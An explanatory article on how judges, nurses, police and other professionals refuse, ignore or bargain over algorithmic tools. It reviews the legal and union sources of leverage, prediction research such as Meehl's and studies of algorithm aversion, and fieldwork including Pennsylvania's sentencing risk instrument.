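# Professional refusal of algorithmic tools and what it has achieved

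## What refusing an algorithm means and how to tell what it achieved

Professional refusal of algorithmic tools means that members of an occupation, individually or together, decline to use such a tool or to accept its use. An algorithmic tool is software that scores, recommends, decides or generates text in work that a professional would otherwise do by judgment. A judge may get an estimate of how likely a defendant is to be rearrested, a nurse may get a score for how urgently a patient needs care, and a translator may get a machine draft to correct. Many professionals use these tools willingly. Others have ignored or boycotted them, bargained over them, or gone to court, and the results range from a changed contract to no change.

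All these occupations involve discretion, the freedom that law, an employer or custom gives trained people to decide cases by their own judgment. Pruss (2023) points out in *Ghosting the Machine*, an interview study of criminal courts in Pennsylvania, that debate about public-sector algorithms often neglects this discretion. A risk assessment instrument, a formula that uses facts about a person to predict the chance of an outcome such as rearrest or child neglect, is usually only advisory. An official still makes the decision that affects the person.

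A refusal is different from an override, which is a single decision that goes against a tool's recommendation. The EU's AI Act provides for overrides. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which sets out the Act's rule on human oversight, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use it, or to disregard or reverse its output. That right presupposes that the tool is part of the work. A doctor can dismiss one alert and still think the alerts are excellent in general. If she has stopped opening them, she has refused the tool, whatever she thinks about any one patient. The two can be hard to tell apart in the data. If a log shows that a doctor rejected 95% of recommendations, she may have weighed every score and found most of them wrong, or she may never have looked.

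Scholars of technology use the word more broadly. Zong and Matias (2023), in *Data Refusal From Below*, define refusal as saying no to how institutions collect or use data, and rejecting the goals or authority behind it. They compare refusals by whose interests they take into account, whether they react to past harm or try to prevent it in future, how far they make change possible, and what penalties the refusers face. Their framework starts from the people most affected by data systems, and professionals fit it awkwardly. A judge who ignores a risk score is the most powerful person in the courtroom, and the defendant might have been better off with the score. But one idea from this literature does apply to professionals. An essay from the Social Science Research Council describes refusal as a strategic act that creates a chance to renegotiate, so a refusal can succeed even if the tool stays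 in use.

### Four forms of refusal

Quiet non-use means ignoring a tool that officially remains in place, without open protest, as most of the judges Pruss interviewed did. The refuser gives up very little but also makes no demand, so the agency can go on reporting that the tool is in service, and a successor who likes the scores can start following them at any time. Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020), in a review of research on algorithms at work, describe a related practice in which people manipulate the inputs until the system produces the score they want.

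In a collective withdrawal of cooperation, people act together and openly by striking, boycotting the tool, or refusing the data entry and training sessions it needs to run. Management must then settle the dispute, and it can identify and punish the people who refused.

Bargained limits are a conditional refusal. A union accepts the tool only on agreed terms, which can cover where it is used, who uses it, and what notice, review and right to overrule it are required. Kellogg and colleagues mention a simple example from outside the professions, an agreement that barred UPS from disciplining drivers on tracking data alone.

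A ban from a court or legislature takes the decision away from the employer. Some campaigns seek only a moratorium, a temporary ban while someone writes a longer-term policy. Others ask for something narrower than a ban on the tool. The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025), for example, is a bill that would protect clinicians who overrule AI outputs. National Nurses United (2026) backed a similar California bill, AB 2575. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, it would have prohibited AI tools from replacing professional judgment in healthcare and prohibited retaliation against workers who override them. The bill tracker GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) page lists it as vetoed, though *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the governor signed rules on how the technology may be used to terminate, override or surveil workers.

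Kellogg and colleagues use different categories: individual action, organizing through online platforms, public critique and legal mobilization. Much of their material concerns people managed by algorithms, such as drivers and freelancers. A professional's tool more often affects someone else, such as a patient or pupil, so the professional has an argument for refusing beyond self-interest, but the refusal could also harm that person. Public critique can accompany any of the open forms of refusal, but on its own it leaves the employer free to keep using the tool.

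### What gives a refusal force

An employer can respond to a refusal by replacing or punishing the professional who refused, or by letting the software do the job alone. A refusal gets its force from whatever prevents the employer from doing these things.

One such obstacle is a legal requirement that a licensed professional make the decision. A 2024 California law forbids health insurers to let software decide whether care is medically necessary and reserves that decision to a licensed physician or other licensed health professional (BenefitsPRO, *California governor vetoes PBM bill and private equity deal review bill*, 2024). An insurer whose reviewers reject a tool therefore cannot lawfully let the tool decide instead. A licence to practise an occupation is a much weaker obstacle. Most US states license social workers and teachers, yet *AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work* (Kawakami, Taylor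 and colleagues, 2025) uses both as examples of occupations exposed to "forced use", where workers often lack the power to refuse a technology. A teaching licence governs who may run a classroom, but the school district usually chooses the grading software.

A licence can also bring a right to refuse a particular order. Under the Texas Occupations Code's *Protection for Refusal to Engage in Certain Conduct*, a nurse may refuse an act in patient care that would break nursing rules or give grounds for reporting her to the state board, provided she gives that reason at the time. Her employer may not punish her for refusing, and no contract can remove the right. Texas also has a procedure called safe harbor. According to the Texas Board of Nursing's *General Information About Safe Harbor* (2020), it protects a nurse who invokes it in good faith from discipline by the board and retaliation by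 her employer. These protections cover a nurse who believes that acting on an algorithm's score would breach her duty to a patient, but probably not one who thinks the score is a waste of time. Under the refusal statute, if a committee of her peers later finds that the act she refused was not a violation, the employer does not break the law by punishing her.

Judges have stronger protection because judicial independence prevents administrators from ordering them to sentence by an advisory score or dismissing them for not reading it. A court system that wants judges to use a tool therefore has to persuade them.

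Professionals with scarce skills can refuse a tool without legal protection. A hospital that cannot find another anaesthetist, for example, will hesitate to lose one over software. But this leverage lasts only until the employer finds a substitute, which may be the tool itself. Visual artists face this risk, and no law reserves illustration for illustrators. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) reports that artists tried to abstain from generative AI, but that employers and clients who disagreed sometimes forced them to use it.

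### Collective agreements, grievances and arbitration

The remaining source of force is a contract right. For most employees, this is a clause in a collective agreement, the binding contract between an employer and a union. The rules below are American.

Once employees have chosen a union, both sides must bargain in good faith over wages, hours and other working conditions, though neither has to concede anything. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) guide *Employer/Union Rights and Obligations* adds that some operational changes may fall outside the duty to bargain, but the employer must still bargain over their effects on staff. A hospital might therefore be free to buy a scoring system without the union's consent but still have to negotiate about workload or discipline. Where the duty applies, the employer may not change conditions until the parties reach agreement or a genuine deadlock.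 The NLRB's *Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative* lists a few exceptions, such as an economic emergency. At deadlock, the employer may impose its last offer. The terms of an expired contract continue while the parties negotiate the next one, so a limit on a tool stays in force during those talks.

If the employer breaks the agreement, the remedy is a formal complaint called a grievance. In the usual process, described in Bloomberg Law's *The 5 Step Workplace Grievance Process*, the employee and a union steward first talk to the immediate supervisor. If that fails, they put the complaint in writing and it goes to higher levels of management. The last step is often arbitration, a binding ruling by a neutral outsider whom the two sides choose together. The arbitrator interprets the contract, so the tool's quality matters only if a clause makes it relevant. The union,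 not the employee, decides whether to take a case to arbitration. The rules are stricter in federal agencies, where every agreement must provide for binding arbitration that only the agency or the union can invoke, according to guidance from the Federal Labor Relations Authority (FLRA).

None of this entitles an employee to refuse on the spot. In the New York Court of Appeals' *Matter of Ferreri v. New York State Thruway Auth* (1984), a highway worker had refused a midnight snow-removal shift. The court applied the "work now, grieve later" rule, under which an employee with access to a grievance procedure must obey an order even with substantial reason to think it violates the agreement. The worker invoked exceptions for orders indisputably beyond management's power and for unusual threats to the employee's own health or safety, but the court found that neither applied. As the court worded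 it, the safety exception would not cover a nurse who fears for her patient.

The FLRA applied the same rule in *VA Medical Center and AFGE Local 2386* (1990). A veterans' hospital had reprimanded a food-service worker who refused to wear earplugs because management had not discussed the policy with his union. The arbitrator and the FLRA both upheld the reprimand. The FLRA cited its earlier holding that even an employer's unlawful failure to bargain does not excuse disobedience. Nurses whose contract forbids a triage score would therefore ordinarily have to keep entering it while their grievance goes forward. A contract clause ordinarily gives them a remedy afterwards, whereas a statute like the Texas one can give them a right to refuse at the bedside.

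### Three possible results and their tests

Refusal can change the terms of deployment, preserve human judgment by keeping the decision with a person, or only delay adoption. One episode may have more than one of these effects, and a headline such as "hospital suspends algorithm" could describe any of them.

Crediting a refusal with changed terms requires estimating what would have happened without it. Managers often amend or abandon software for their own reasons, so a change that follows a protest is weak evidence that the protest caused it. Comparison with a similar workplace where nobody protested is much better evidence, and so is a document in which the decision-maker gave reasons before anyone could claim credit for the change.

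It also matters whether the new term binds the employer. A promise of "human oversight" may not require the employer to change anything. A term has been shown to bind only when the employer wanted to do something it forbids and either held back or lost before an arbitrator or a court.

A decision reflects human judgment only if a person really made it, and job titles and signatures do not establish that. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 workers about the systems they used. Clinicians could accept or reject a system's suggestions. Bankers had to explain the software's loan decisions to customers. Staff who worked under scheduling systems had come to be expected to follow the output. *From Tool to Agent* uses the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for the mismatch that arises when a worker answers for an outcome that the system determined. To tell these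 arrangements apart, one would want to know how often people depart from the recommendation, whether they examine the case before seeing the recommendation, and what happens to them when they disagree.

Even when a person really makes the decision, it can be worse than the algorithm's, so evaluating a refusal also requires checking whether the person decided better, by a measure fixed in advance. The studies Pruss reviews had mixed results. In Kentucky, judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, whereas staff screening child-neglect reports in Pennsylvania narrowed a racial gap in their algorithm's recommendations.

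A refusal delayed a tool rather than stopped it if the tool later returned. The tool can come back under a new name, from another vendor, or as a feature of a larger software package. Checking one year after a protest may be too soon if the contract or budget runs for three years. A delay can still be useful if someone uses the time to find and fix a fault.

### An invented example

The following case is invented. A hospital's emergency department uses a triage score, software that ranks arriving patients by urgency. On 2 March, 70 of its 90 nurses sign a letter against the score and stop entering it in patients' charts. On 11 March, the board cuts the hospital's budget by 6%. On 19 March, an audit finds that, of the last 100 patients who went on to intensive care, the score had rated 18 as non-urgent. On 31 March, the hospital switches the score off. The union calls the decision a victory,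 the finance director cites savings, and the medical director cites safety.

Each of them may be sincere, and each has a reason to prefer their own account. Records from before the announcement are more useful:

| Record | If the protest was the cause | If the budget was the cause | If the audit was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated minutes and emails | Dropping the score first comes up in discussions of the letter | It first comes up on a list of possible savings | It first comes up with the audit's findings |
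| Budget papers | Costlier and less useful software survives | Other tools of similar cost go too | The saving hardly figures |
| A sister hospital with the same score and no protest | It keeps the score, despite a similar cut and the same audit | It drops the score if it faces a similar cut | It drops the score once it has the audit |
| Later events | The score returns only after talks with the nurses | It returns when the money does | It returns when a repaired version passes a new audit |

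The vendor contract could undermine all three explanations. If it requires 60 days' notice and the hospital's termination letter is dated 30 January, the decision came before the protest, the cut and the audit. Any of them could then count as a cause only if there is evidence that managers saw it coming.

The causes may also be linked. If the hospital commissioned the audit because nurses had been complaining since the autumn, their objections worked through the audit, and treating it as a rival explanation would understate what they achieved. Usage logs matter for a similar reason, since a score that nurses already ignored nine times out of ten is easy to cut. And if the papers show that the hospital would have cut the score in the April savings round anyway, the protest only got it removed a few weeks sooner.

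Records are sometimes detailed enough to show why a tool changed. Pennsylvania's state commission revised its sentencing tool in public, step by step, so Pruss could trace one change to hostile public testimony and others to an outside audit.

Even if the minutes favour the nurses, the other tests remain. The hospital could repeat the audit in the autumn, with nurses ranking patients unaided. If they rate as non-urgent 25 of the next 100 patients who go on to intensive care, the refusal has preserved human judgment, but that judgment has done worse than the software on this measure, though with samples this small the difference could be chance. A year later the hospital might install new patient-record software with a triage score already switched on. If the nurses had obtained a written promise that no score would return without their agreement, the installation would be the first test of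 that promise.

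## Arguments for and against relying on professionals to refuse

In the invented triage dispute, the nurses could get everything they asked for and patients could still end up worse off. Relying on professionals to refuse bad tools makes sense only if they can usually tell a bad tool from a good one, act on that knowledge for the sake of the people they serve, and have enough power for their refusal to matter.

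### What users can see

People who use a tool every day may notice its failures before anyone else does. A nurse sees the patient as well as the score, so she can notice that a man rated non-urgent is turning grey, while her manager may see only monthly totals. In *Professional Judgment in an Era of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, the legal scholar Frank Pasquale gives a related reason for keeping doctors involved in routine care. The cases in which a patient's values should change the treatment are very hard to list in advance, so a hospital that takes doctors out of routine encounters loses its chance to spot them.

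The best reply is that users see individual errors, which do not show whether the tool is worse than the alternative. If a score misses 10 of 100 urgent patients, the nurses will remember those 10 alarming cases, even if they would have missed 20 without it. Some errors also stay hidden. When a judge detains a defendant whom the tool rated low-risk, nobody learns whether he would have been rearrested. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) reviews experiments in which people were poor at judging algorithmic predictions and usually departed from them in the wrong cases. He also cites a more encouraging evaluation from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of their tool's errors.

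An employer could use its own logs to test the argument that users detect failures early. If they do, the cases they flag should contain more real errors than a random sample of the cases they let pass, and their complaints should come before the audit that confirms the fault.

### Professions as intermediaries

Pasquale's main argument, which is about goals, is that plans to replace professionals with software make two mistakes. One is reductionism, breaking a job into tasks and treating each as a response to a stimulus. The other is functionalism, the assumption that a school or hospital has one agreed function that a machine could perform equally well.

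People disagree about what medicine and teaching are for. Pasquale describes a patient with advanced heart failure who will probably die within three months without open-heart surgery, and has a 10% chance of living eleven more months with it. Data can't determine how low the odds must fall before surgery stops being worthwhile, so the patient, the family and the doctors have to talk it over. He concludes that professionals must stand between the technology and the people it is meant to help. He adds that professions and unions can slow automation, which gives a society time to govern it democratically.

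Disagreement about goals is a good reason to keep a person in that conversation, but a much weaker reason to refuse to use a tool for a factual question within it. The heart patient's choice depends on the 10% figure, and if a formula estimates that figure better than the surgeon does, refusing the formula leaves the patient worse informed. Pasquale accepts part of this argument, noting that US doctors routinely perform unnecessary procedures and that software might nudge them away from some.

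He also claims that any plausible AI substitute would be far inferior to a skilled practitioner. That claim needs a new test, because his latest references date from 2018 and chatbots can now discuss such choices with patients at length. The claim would fail that test if patients who talked to software understood their odds as well as patients who talked to a doctor, and regretted their decisions no more often.

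### Complaint, exit and bargaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organization in decline. People can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. He argued that complaint works better when the people complaining could credibly leave. A hospital, for example, has reason to listen to nurses who could easily find work elsewhere. But exit can also weaken complaint, because those who care most about quality may leave first. Quietly not using a tool is also a form of exit, and it has a similar drawback because nobody learns what was wrong with the tool.

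Hirschman's argument implies that, given similar tools and complaints, employers will concede more to staff who are hard to replace, whether with other people or with the tool itself. If easily replaced translators obtained terms as good as those of scarce anaesthetists, something other than the power to leave would have to explain it. This comparison leaves out judges because their independence already protects them.

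Collective bargaining turns complaints into contract terms, and its supporters see it as a form of democratic control over algorithms. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (Mei and Broyde, 2025) argues that algorithms exercise public power when governments use them to allocate benefits or assess criminal risk, so representative communities, such as tribal governments and tenant councils, should be able to consent to, contest or refuse them. Unions are also representative, since their members elect their leaders, and an agreement such as the one between the US health system Kaiser Permanente and its unions gives workers a say in how technology enters their jobs.

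However, a nurses' union answers to nurses, and patients have no vote in it. Green proposes giving the decision to the wider public. A government agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing, show evidence that any promised human oversight works, and get approval from the public or a democratically accountable body. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments already need the city council's approval to use surveillance technology.

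Bargaining counts as control if it leads to changes in what a tool does, or where management may use it, that do not occur in similar workplaces without a union. It is only consultation if unions mostly receive notice of decisions management has already made.

### The record of statistical prediction

The most serious objection to relying on professionals is that they often predict worse than a formula. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons of the two. Grove and Meehl (1996) report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the formula did at least as well as the experts in every one.

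What may be the earliest comparison of professional judgement with a statistical method dates from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess took the records of 3,000 Illinois parolees and counted how many of 21 factors, such as the number of previous offences, were favourable or unfavourable in each case. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizable fraction of cases undecided.

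Grove and Meehl then describe a larger analysis, of 136 studies that predicted health or human behaviour:

| Result | Studies |
|---|---|
| Formula clearly more accurate | 64 |
| About equal | 64 |
| Human judges clearly more accurate | 8 |

A clear difference meant a gap roughly as large as that between 60% and 50% correct. In most of the studies, the human judges had all the information the formula used, and more. Their training and experience made little difference to how they compared with the formula. The eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common, so they did not point to a field in which experts could be relied on to beat the formula. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full report of the analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, puts the formulas' average advantage at about 10%. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covers 67 studies of mental health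 practitioners, also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate.

These studies compare a formula with an unaided person, whereas most professionals choose between working with a tool and working without it. The formula and the person tied in nearly half the studies, so refusing the formula there would not have reduced accuracy, although Grove and Meehl point out that formulas are usually cheaper. A formula tested by researchers may also be much better than the product an employer buys. Green lists government algorithms in policing, education and welfare with high error rates. A judge setting bail also has to weigh more than the chance of rearrest.

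None of this shows that professional judgment is generally more accurate. Software has also improved enormously since 1996, so the old comparisons probably understate what a good current tool can do. An objection to a particular refusal, though, needs local evidence. If the objection is right, a hospital whose staff refuse a tool that has proved accurate on its own patients should have worse results, on a measure chosen beforehand, than a similar hospital that uses the tool. If its results are no worse, the formula's advantage did not carry over to that workplace.

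### Algorithm aversion

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments to test one explanation for why people reject a formula that predicts better than they do. In the first, 361 people at a university laboratory played an admissions officer and forecast how well real business students had done. The experimenters randomly assigned them to four groups. Over 15 practice forecasts, one group saw how a statistical model performed, another saw how their own forecasts performed, and a third saw both, while the fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus on ten further forecasts, which paid $1 for each one close enough to the truth.

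People who had seen the model perform, and make mistakes, were less likely to choose it. Their average confidence in it was about 2.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 among those who had skipped the practice. Seeing their own mistakes did not put people off their own forecasts in the same way. The effect recurred when other participants ranked US states by airline passengers, where human error was nearly twice the model's. Across the five experiments, people who saw both forecasters perform were among the least likely to bet on the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better.

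People distrust algorithms less consistently than is usually claimed. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that participants in earlier experiments often preferred an algorithm if they had not seen it err. In one of their own experiments, people guessing a stranger's weight from a photograph moved 45% of the way towards advice labelled as an algorithm's, but only 30% towards identical advice labelled as other people's. *AI aversion or appreciation* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies, found a modest preference for AI where people thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they preferred humans, by a wider margin. Patients, defendants and pupils usually want personal treatment, so one would expect aversion in professional work.

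Most of the people in these experiments were students or online volunteers, but Logg and colleagues also recruited 70 professionals who worked in US national security. These professionals gave little weight to advice from either people or algorithms. With algorithmic advice, their forecasts were less accurate than those of lay people. This is a reason to be wary of experts' confidence, but the result rests on three forecasting questions, and the advice for one of them was badly wrong.

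A professional may also give up on a tool after seeing it err for the good reason that the tool is bad. If aversion drives refusal, we would expect professionals to abandon tools after conspicuous mistakes whether or not the tools outperform them, whereas if they are judging quality, they should keep only the tools that outperform them.

### Territory and income

The sociologist Andrew Abbott, in *The System of Professions* (1988), described professions as competitors for control over particular kinds of work. On that view, doctors who call diagnosis a matter of judgment are also defending their claim to do it. Magali Sarfatti Larson had made a sharper criticism in 1977, in a passage that Pasquale quotes. She argued that people with specialized knowledge can organize, control who acquires it, and then make a deal with the state to protect their market. Occupational licensing limits how many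 people may sell a service, which tends to raise the price, so licensed professionals have a financial motive to resist software that lets unlicensed people do the work.

A selfish motive does not make an objection false. A radiologist who fears for her job may still be right that the software misses tumours. Pasquale answers instead that the interests of professionals and the public need not conflict, particularly if public funding gives everyone access to good services. This answer is weaker because it shows only that those interests can coincide.

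Some evidence that looks like professionals defending their territory may also reflect people's general tendency to overrate their own judgment. Dietvorst and colleagues noticed that people were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves, and suggested that aversion may be stronger among those whose forecasts an algorithm threatens to replace. Logg and colleagues found the same gap within one experiment among people with no profession to protect, of whom 88% chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate but only 66% chose it over their own.

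The settlement terms that refusers accept reveal more about their motives. A union mainly concerned with income should drop its objections once its members have job guarantees, even if the tool is unchanged. If a union gives up pay to get an independent accuracy test, income is probably not its main concern.

### Promised oversight as cover for a flawed tool

Green argues that when an employer or government gives professionals the right to overrule a flawed tool, the promise of oversight makes the tool look safe enough to adopt without making it safe. He examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He argues that most evidence suggests people cannot do the checking these policies expect of them.

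Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment instrument, when sentencing. The court relied on judges' discretion to guard against the tool's faults, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because the score is useless unless it is allowed to change some sentences, and allowing that raises the worry that led the court to insist on discretion.

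Oversight also shifts blame from the tool to the people using it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man on a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. By the chief's own account, the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks even perfect oversight would have a drawback, because critics would find it harder to argue that an agency should not use the tool at all.

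This is awkward for unions that bargain for a human final decision, since the clause may help the employer defend buying the tool. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly, so an employer could also win over reluctant staff by granting a right to adjust that changes very few decisions. Unlike refusing to have the tool at all, quiet non-use has the same weakness, because an agency can cite the judges who ignore its scores as the human check on them.

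The best reply is that overrides can provide evidence against a tool. Some faults appear only in use, after a tool has been approved, so someone has to report them. A nurse who must record why she rejected a score is well placed to do this. Green himself wants agencies to keep monitoring how staff use a tool after adopting it, and he accepts that better design could improve oversight, for example by having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. His argument would be much weaker if agencies regularly repaired or dropped tools because of their override records, and stronger if agencies kept tools despite many recorded overrides and disciplined only front-line staff after a failure.

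### Whose interests refusers represent

Professionals owe duties to the people they serve, but those people did not choose them as representatives, and some would be better off with the tool. Green cites evidence from several US jurisdictions that judges frequently override a tool's recommendations to release defendants and detain them instead. A judge who refuses to use the tool at all cannot be acting for both these defendants, who would want its recommendations followed, and defendants with high risk scores, who would want them ignored.

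The same split can occur among patients. Suppose 100 urgent patients arrive at a hospital, ten of whom do not speak the local language. A triage score correctly identifies as urgent 88 of the 90 local speakers but only two of the other ten. Nurses working without the score identify 73 of the local speakers and seven of the others.

| Policy | Local speakers identified (of 90) | Others identified (of 10) | Total |
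|---|---|---|---|
| Score for everyone | 88 | 2 | 90 |
| Nurses alone | 73 | 7 | 80 |
| Score for local speakers, nurses for the rest | 88 | 7 | 95 |

When nurses refuse to use the score at all, they protect the smaller group, but ten additional urgent patients go unrecognized overall. Accepting the score everywhere fails the people it serves worst. Negotiating a limit on where the hospital uses it works better than either, but nurses can propose such a limit only if someone has measured the results for each group separately.

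Refusers can also serve other people while defending themselves. Pasquale writes that in the mid-2000s, doctors in New York and Connecticut sued insurers that were rating them on "cost-effectiveness", which often meant how profitable a doctor's practice was for the insurer. The doctors were protecting their own reputations, but they sued on consumer protection grounds. The settlements required the insurers to disclose how they calculated the ratings and to let doctors contest them. Patients choosing a doctor had as much reason to want these changes as the doctors did.

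When professionals who refuse a tool say they speak for patients or pupils, one way to check is to ask them in advance what result would make them accept it. If the tool achieves that result and they raise a new objection, they are probably protecting something other than the interests of those patients or pupils. It would also help to show patients how often the tool and the professionals each get it wrong, then ask whether they agree with the refusal.

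## Fieldwork on judges, police and clinicians who ignored their tools

Professionals can ignore a tool out of distrust, out of self-interest, or because they have better local knowledge. Usage logs don't show which reason applies, so several researchers have asked professionals for their reasons or watched them at work. In one Pennsylvania study, almost all the judges ignored a new sentencing tool, most often because they had no use for the information it provided.

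### Pennsylvania's sentencing tool

In 2010, Pennsylvania's legislature ordered the state's Sentencing Commission to develop a risk assessment instrument for sentencing. The Commission meant it to help judges identify candidates for alternatives to prison. The Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument estimated the risk of a new conviction within three years of release. It added up points for age, gender, prior convictions, the type of the current offence and any juvenile record. Defendants under 21 got five points for their age, and those over 49 got none. The total, from 0 to 18, put the defendant in a low, typical or high category.

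Judges never saw the total risk score. A small box on their sentencing form read "Additional Information" if the risk was low or high, and "NA" if it was in between. Additional information usually meant a pre-sentence investigation report, which describes the defendant's background. For the tool to affect a sentence as intended, the box had to prompt a judge to order a report they would not otherwise have ordered, and the report then had to change the judge's mind.

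Pruss recounts that the Commission received over 100 public testimonies between 2017 and 2019, most of them hostile. Civil liberties groups, academics and community organizations warned that the tool would reproduce racial bias, and probation officers said it would add work for already overwhelmed departments. Commission staff told Pruss that the law required them to build something. They removed the most controversial parts of the earlier versions one by one and asked for more comments each time. The Commission also had researchers at Carnegie Mellon University audit the tool in 2019.

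| Feature | Who objected | What the Commission did |
|---|---|---|
| Judges see the risk score and a chart comparing the defendant with others | Public testimony | Removed both |
| The tool predicts rearrest | Public testimony, because arrests partly reflect racial profiling | Switched to reconviction |
| Separate scale for violent crime | Auditors, because of too many false alarms | Dropped it |
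| Threshold for "high risk" | Auditors, who wanted it higher | Raised it |
| The high-risk category itself | Auditors, because of low accuracy | Kept it |
| Gender as a factor | Auditors | Kept it |
| Extra reports to write | Probation officers | Provided no extra resources |

The Commission adopted the tool later in 2019 and launched it in July 2020. It had planned six months of training for judges, but staff said the pandemic derailed their information campaign.

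### Why the judges ignored it

Pruss approached 86 judges and interviewed 15 of them in five counties, along with three probation officers and four current or former Commission staff. The 15 probably knew more than most judges about risk assessment, since some of the others declined because they knew so little about the tool. Even so, only two of the 15 said they regularly consulted it, and neither could remember a case in which it had affected whether they ordered a report.

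The judges had settled habits about when to order a report, and none wanted to change. Some ordered one in every trial case, some only in serious cases and some almost never. Nearly half found the reports of little help, because in many counties they contain what a judge can learn by talking to the defendant. Many judges also knew very little about the tool. Several asked Pruss to show them where on the form the recommendation appeared. One did not believe that the county used such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview.

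When Pruss probed further, judges raised broader objections. About half said a formula would ignore the defendant's humanity. Others worried about racial bias, or thought experienced judges did better without help. One said they had been "elected to be a judge, not a robot." Nine said judges don't like being told what to do, but none of them thought this applied to themselves.

Pruss concludes that distrust of algorithms, the usual explanation from laboratory experiments, was secondary. She notes that it came up only later in the interviews, but this is weak evidence, because it is easier to tell a researcher that a tool is useless than to admit resenting it. Her stronger evidence is that a narrow majority of the judges supported risk assessment at some stage of the criminal process, and some of the keenest supporters ignored this tool because their county already had a more detailed one.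 Pruss has worked with activists against such technology and is not neutral, but the Commission's own data also indicate that judges ignored the tool, since its launch produced no corresponding change in how often they ordered reports.

### Who changed what in Pennsylvania

The Commission's initial analysis also found no effect on sentencing. The judges were only partly responsible for that, because public opponents had weakened the tool before any judge could ignore it, so that it showed judges two words instead of a number. The judges said that reports hardly ever changed their sentences, so even full compliance with those two words might have altered few sentences.

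The public testimony changed the terms of deployment, but its effect on sentences is unknown because judges might have ignored the original version too. Hannah Sassaman, a Philadelphia organizer who had testified against the tool, considered the outcome a partial win and called the adopted version "considerably less damaging."

By ignoring the tool, judges mainly prevented extra reports, which may have mattered to defendants because a report can take 60 days or longer. Ordering one for a low-risk defendant who faces a short sentence could mean weeks of additional jail, and one judge gave this as a reason for not following the tool. A probation officer had feared "a flood of cases" that the department could not handle, and was relieved when it never came. Judges might also have taken "Additional Information" as a sign that the defendant was dangerous, although low-risk defendants got the same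 label. These were fears about what would happen if judges used the tool, and nobody has measured how much harm judges avoided by ignoring it. It is also unknown how many defendants might have received an alternative to prison if a judge had looked at the box and ordered a report.

The tool also stayed officially in place. Pruss objects that its existence satisfied the legislature's mandate and gave the false impression that the state had done something about mass incarceration.

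### Judges who use scores selectively

Judges who see a defendant's risk score often use it when it suits them. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges in four large US criminal courts, 44% of those handling pretrial hearings there. In these hearings, which typically last about five minutes, a judge decides whether to detain or release a defendant before trial. One judge found the scores helpful only when they were very high or very low. Another relied on them most when he had no time to read the file.

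A third judge, whom Esthappan calls Garcia, dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing about 0.1 grams of crack, because the score came from a long criminal history. Months later, Esthappan watched Garcia interrupt a defense lawyer to order detention for a man who had a low score but was accused of using a high-capacity gun magazine.

Scores also helped protect judges from political criticism. One admitted that when a victim wanted someone locked up, he would sometimes cite the score to justify releasing them. When a score was inconvenient, judges would say they were ruling "despite the" score. A judge who releases someone who then hurts a person may end up in the newspaper, while detaining a low-risk defendant has no political consequences. Esthappan argues that judges often used the scores to legitimize punitive decisions.

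These judges kept control of the decision, but a defendant in their courtrooms could not count on either the formula or a judgment made independently of it. The opponents in Pennsylvania got the number off the form, which also made it harder for judges to use the tool this way.

### Foot-dragging and bad data

The Stanford sociologist Angèle Christin began studying four criminal courts in 2015, three in the United States and one in France. According to *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (Stanford News, 2017), many judges and prosecutors did not use their risk assessment tools, and many court employees questioned the reliability of tools made by for-profit companies. A former prosecutor told her that the output was only as good as the input, and that "the input is controversial."

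In *Algorithms in practice*, Christin describes how web journalists and legal professionals both limited the effect of algorithms on their work by foot-dragging, gaming them and criticizing them openly. Journalists have far less independence than judges, so people evidently do not need a judge's independence to quietly ignore a tool, at least where managers encourage its use without enforcing it.

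Another sociologist, Sarah Brayne, began fieldwork at the Los Angeles Police Department in 2013. The department was using PredPol, software that marks small areas where property crime is likely, and Operation LASER, which gave people points for things like gang affiliation and contact with the police. The Intercept's *How the LAPD and Palantir Use Data to Justify Racist Policing* (2021) describes one of her rides in a patrol car. The officer had a printout of the PredPol areas because the car's laptop had trouble loading web pages. He typed in his location by hand instead of letting the car's tracker record it, and explained that the union opposed the tracking of officers. Other officers in the department gave a captain a Ouija board to make fun of his trust in algorithms.

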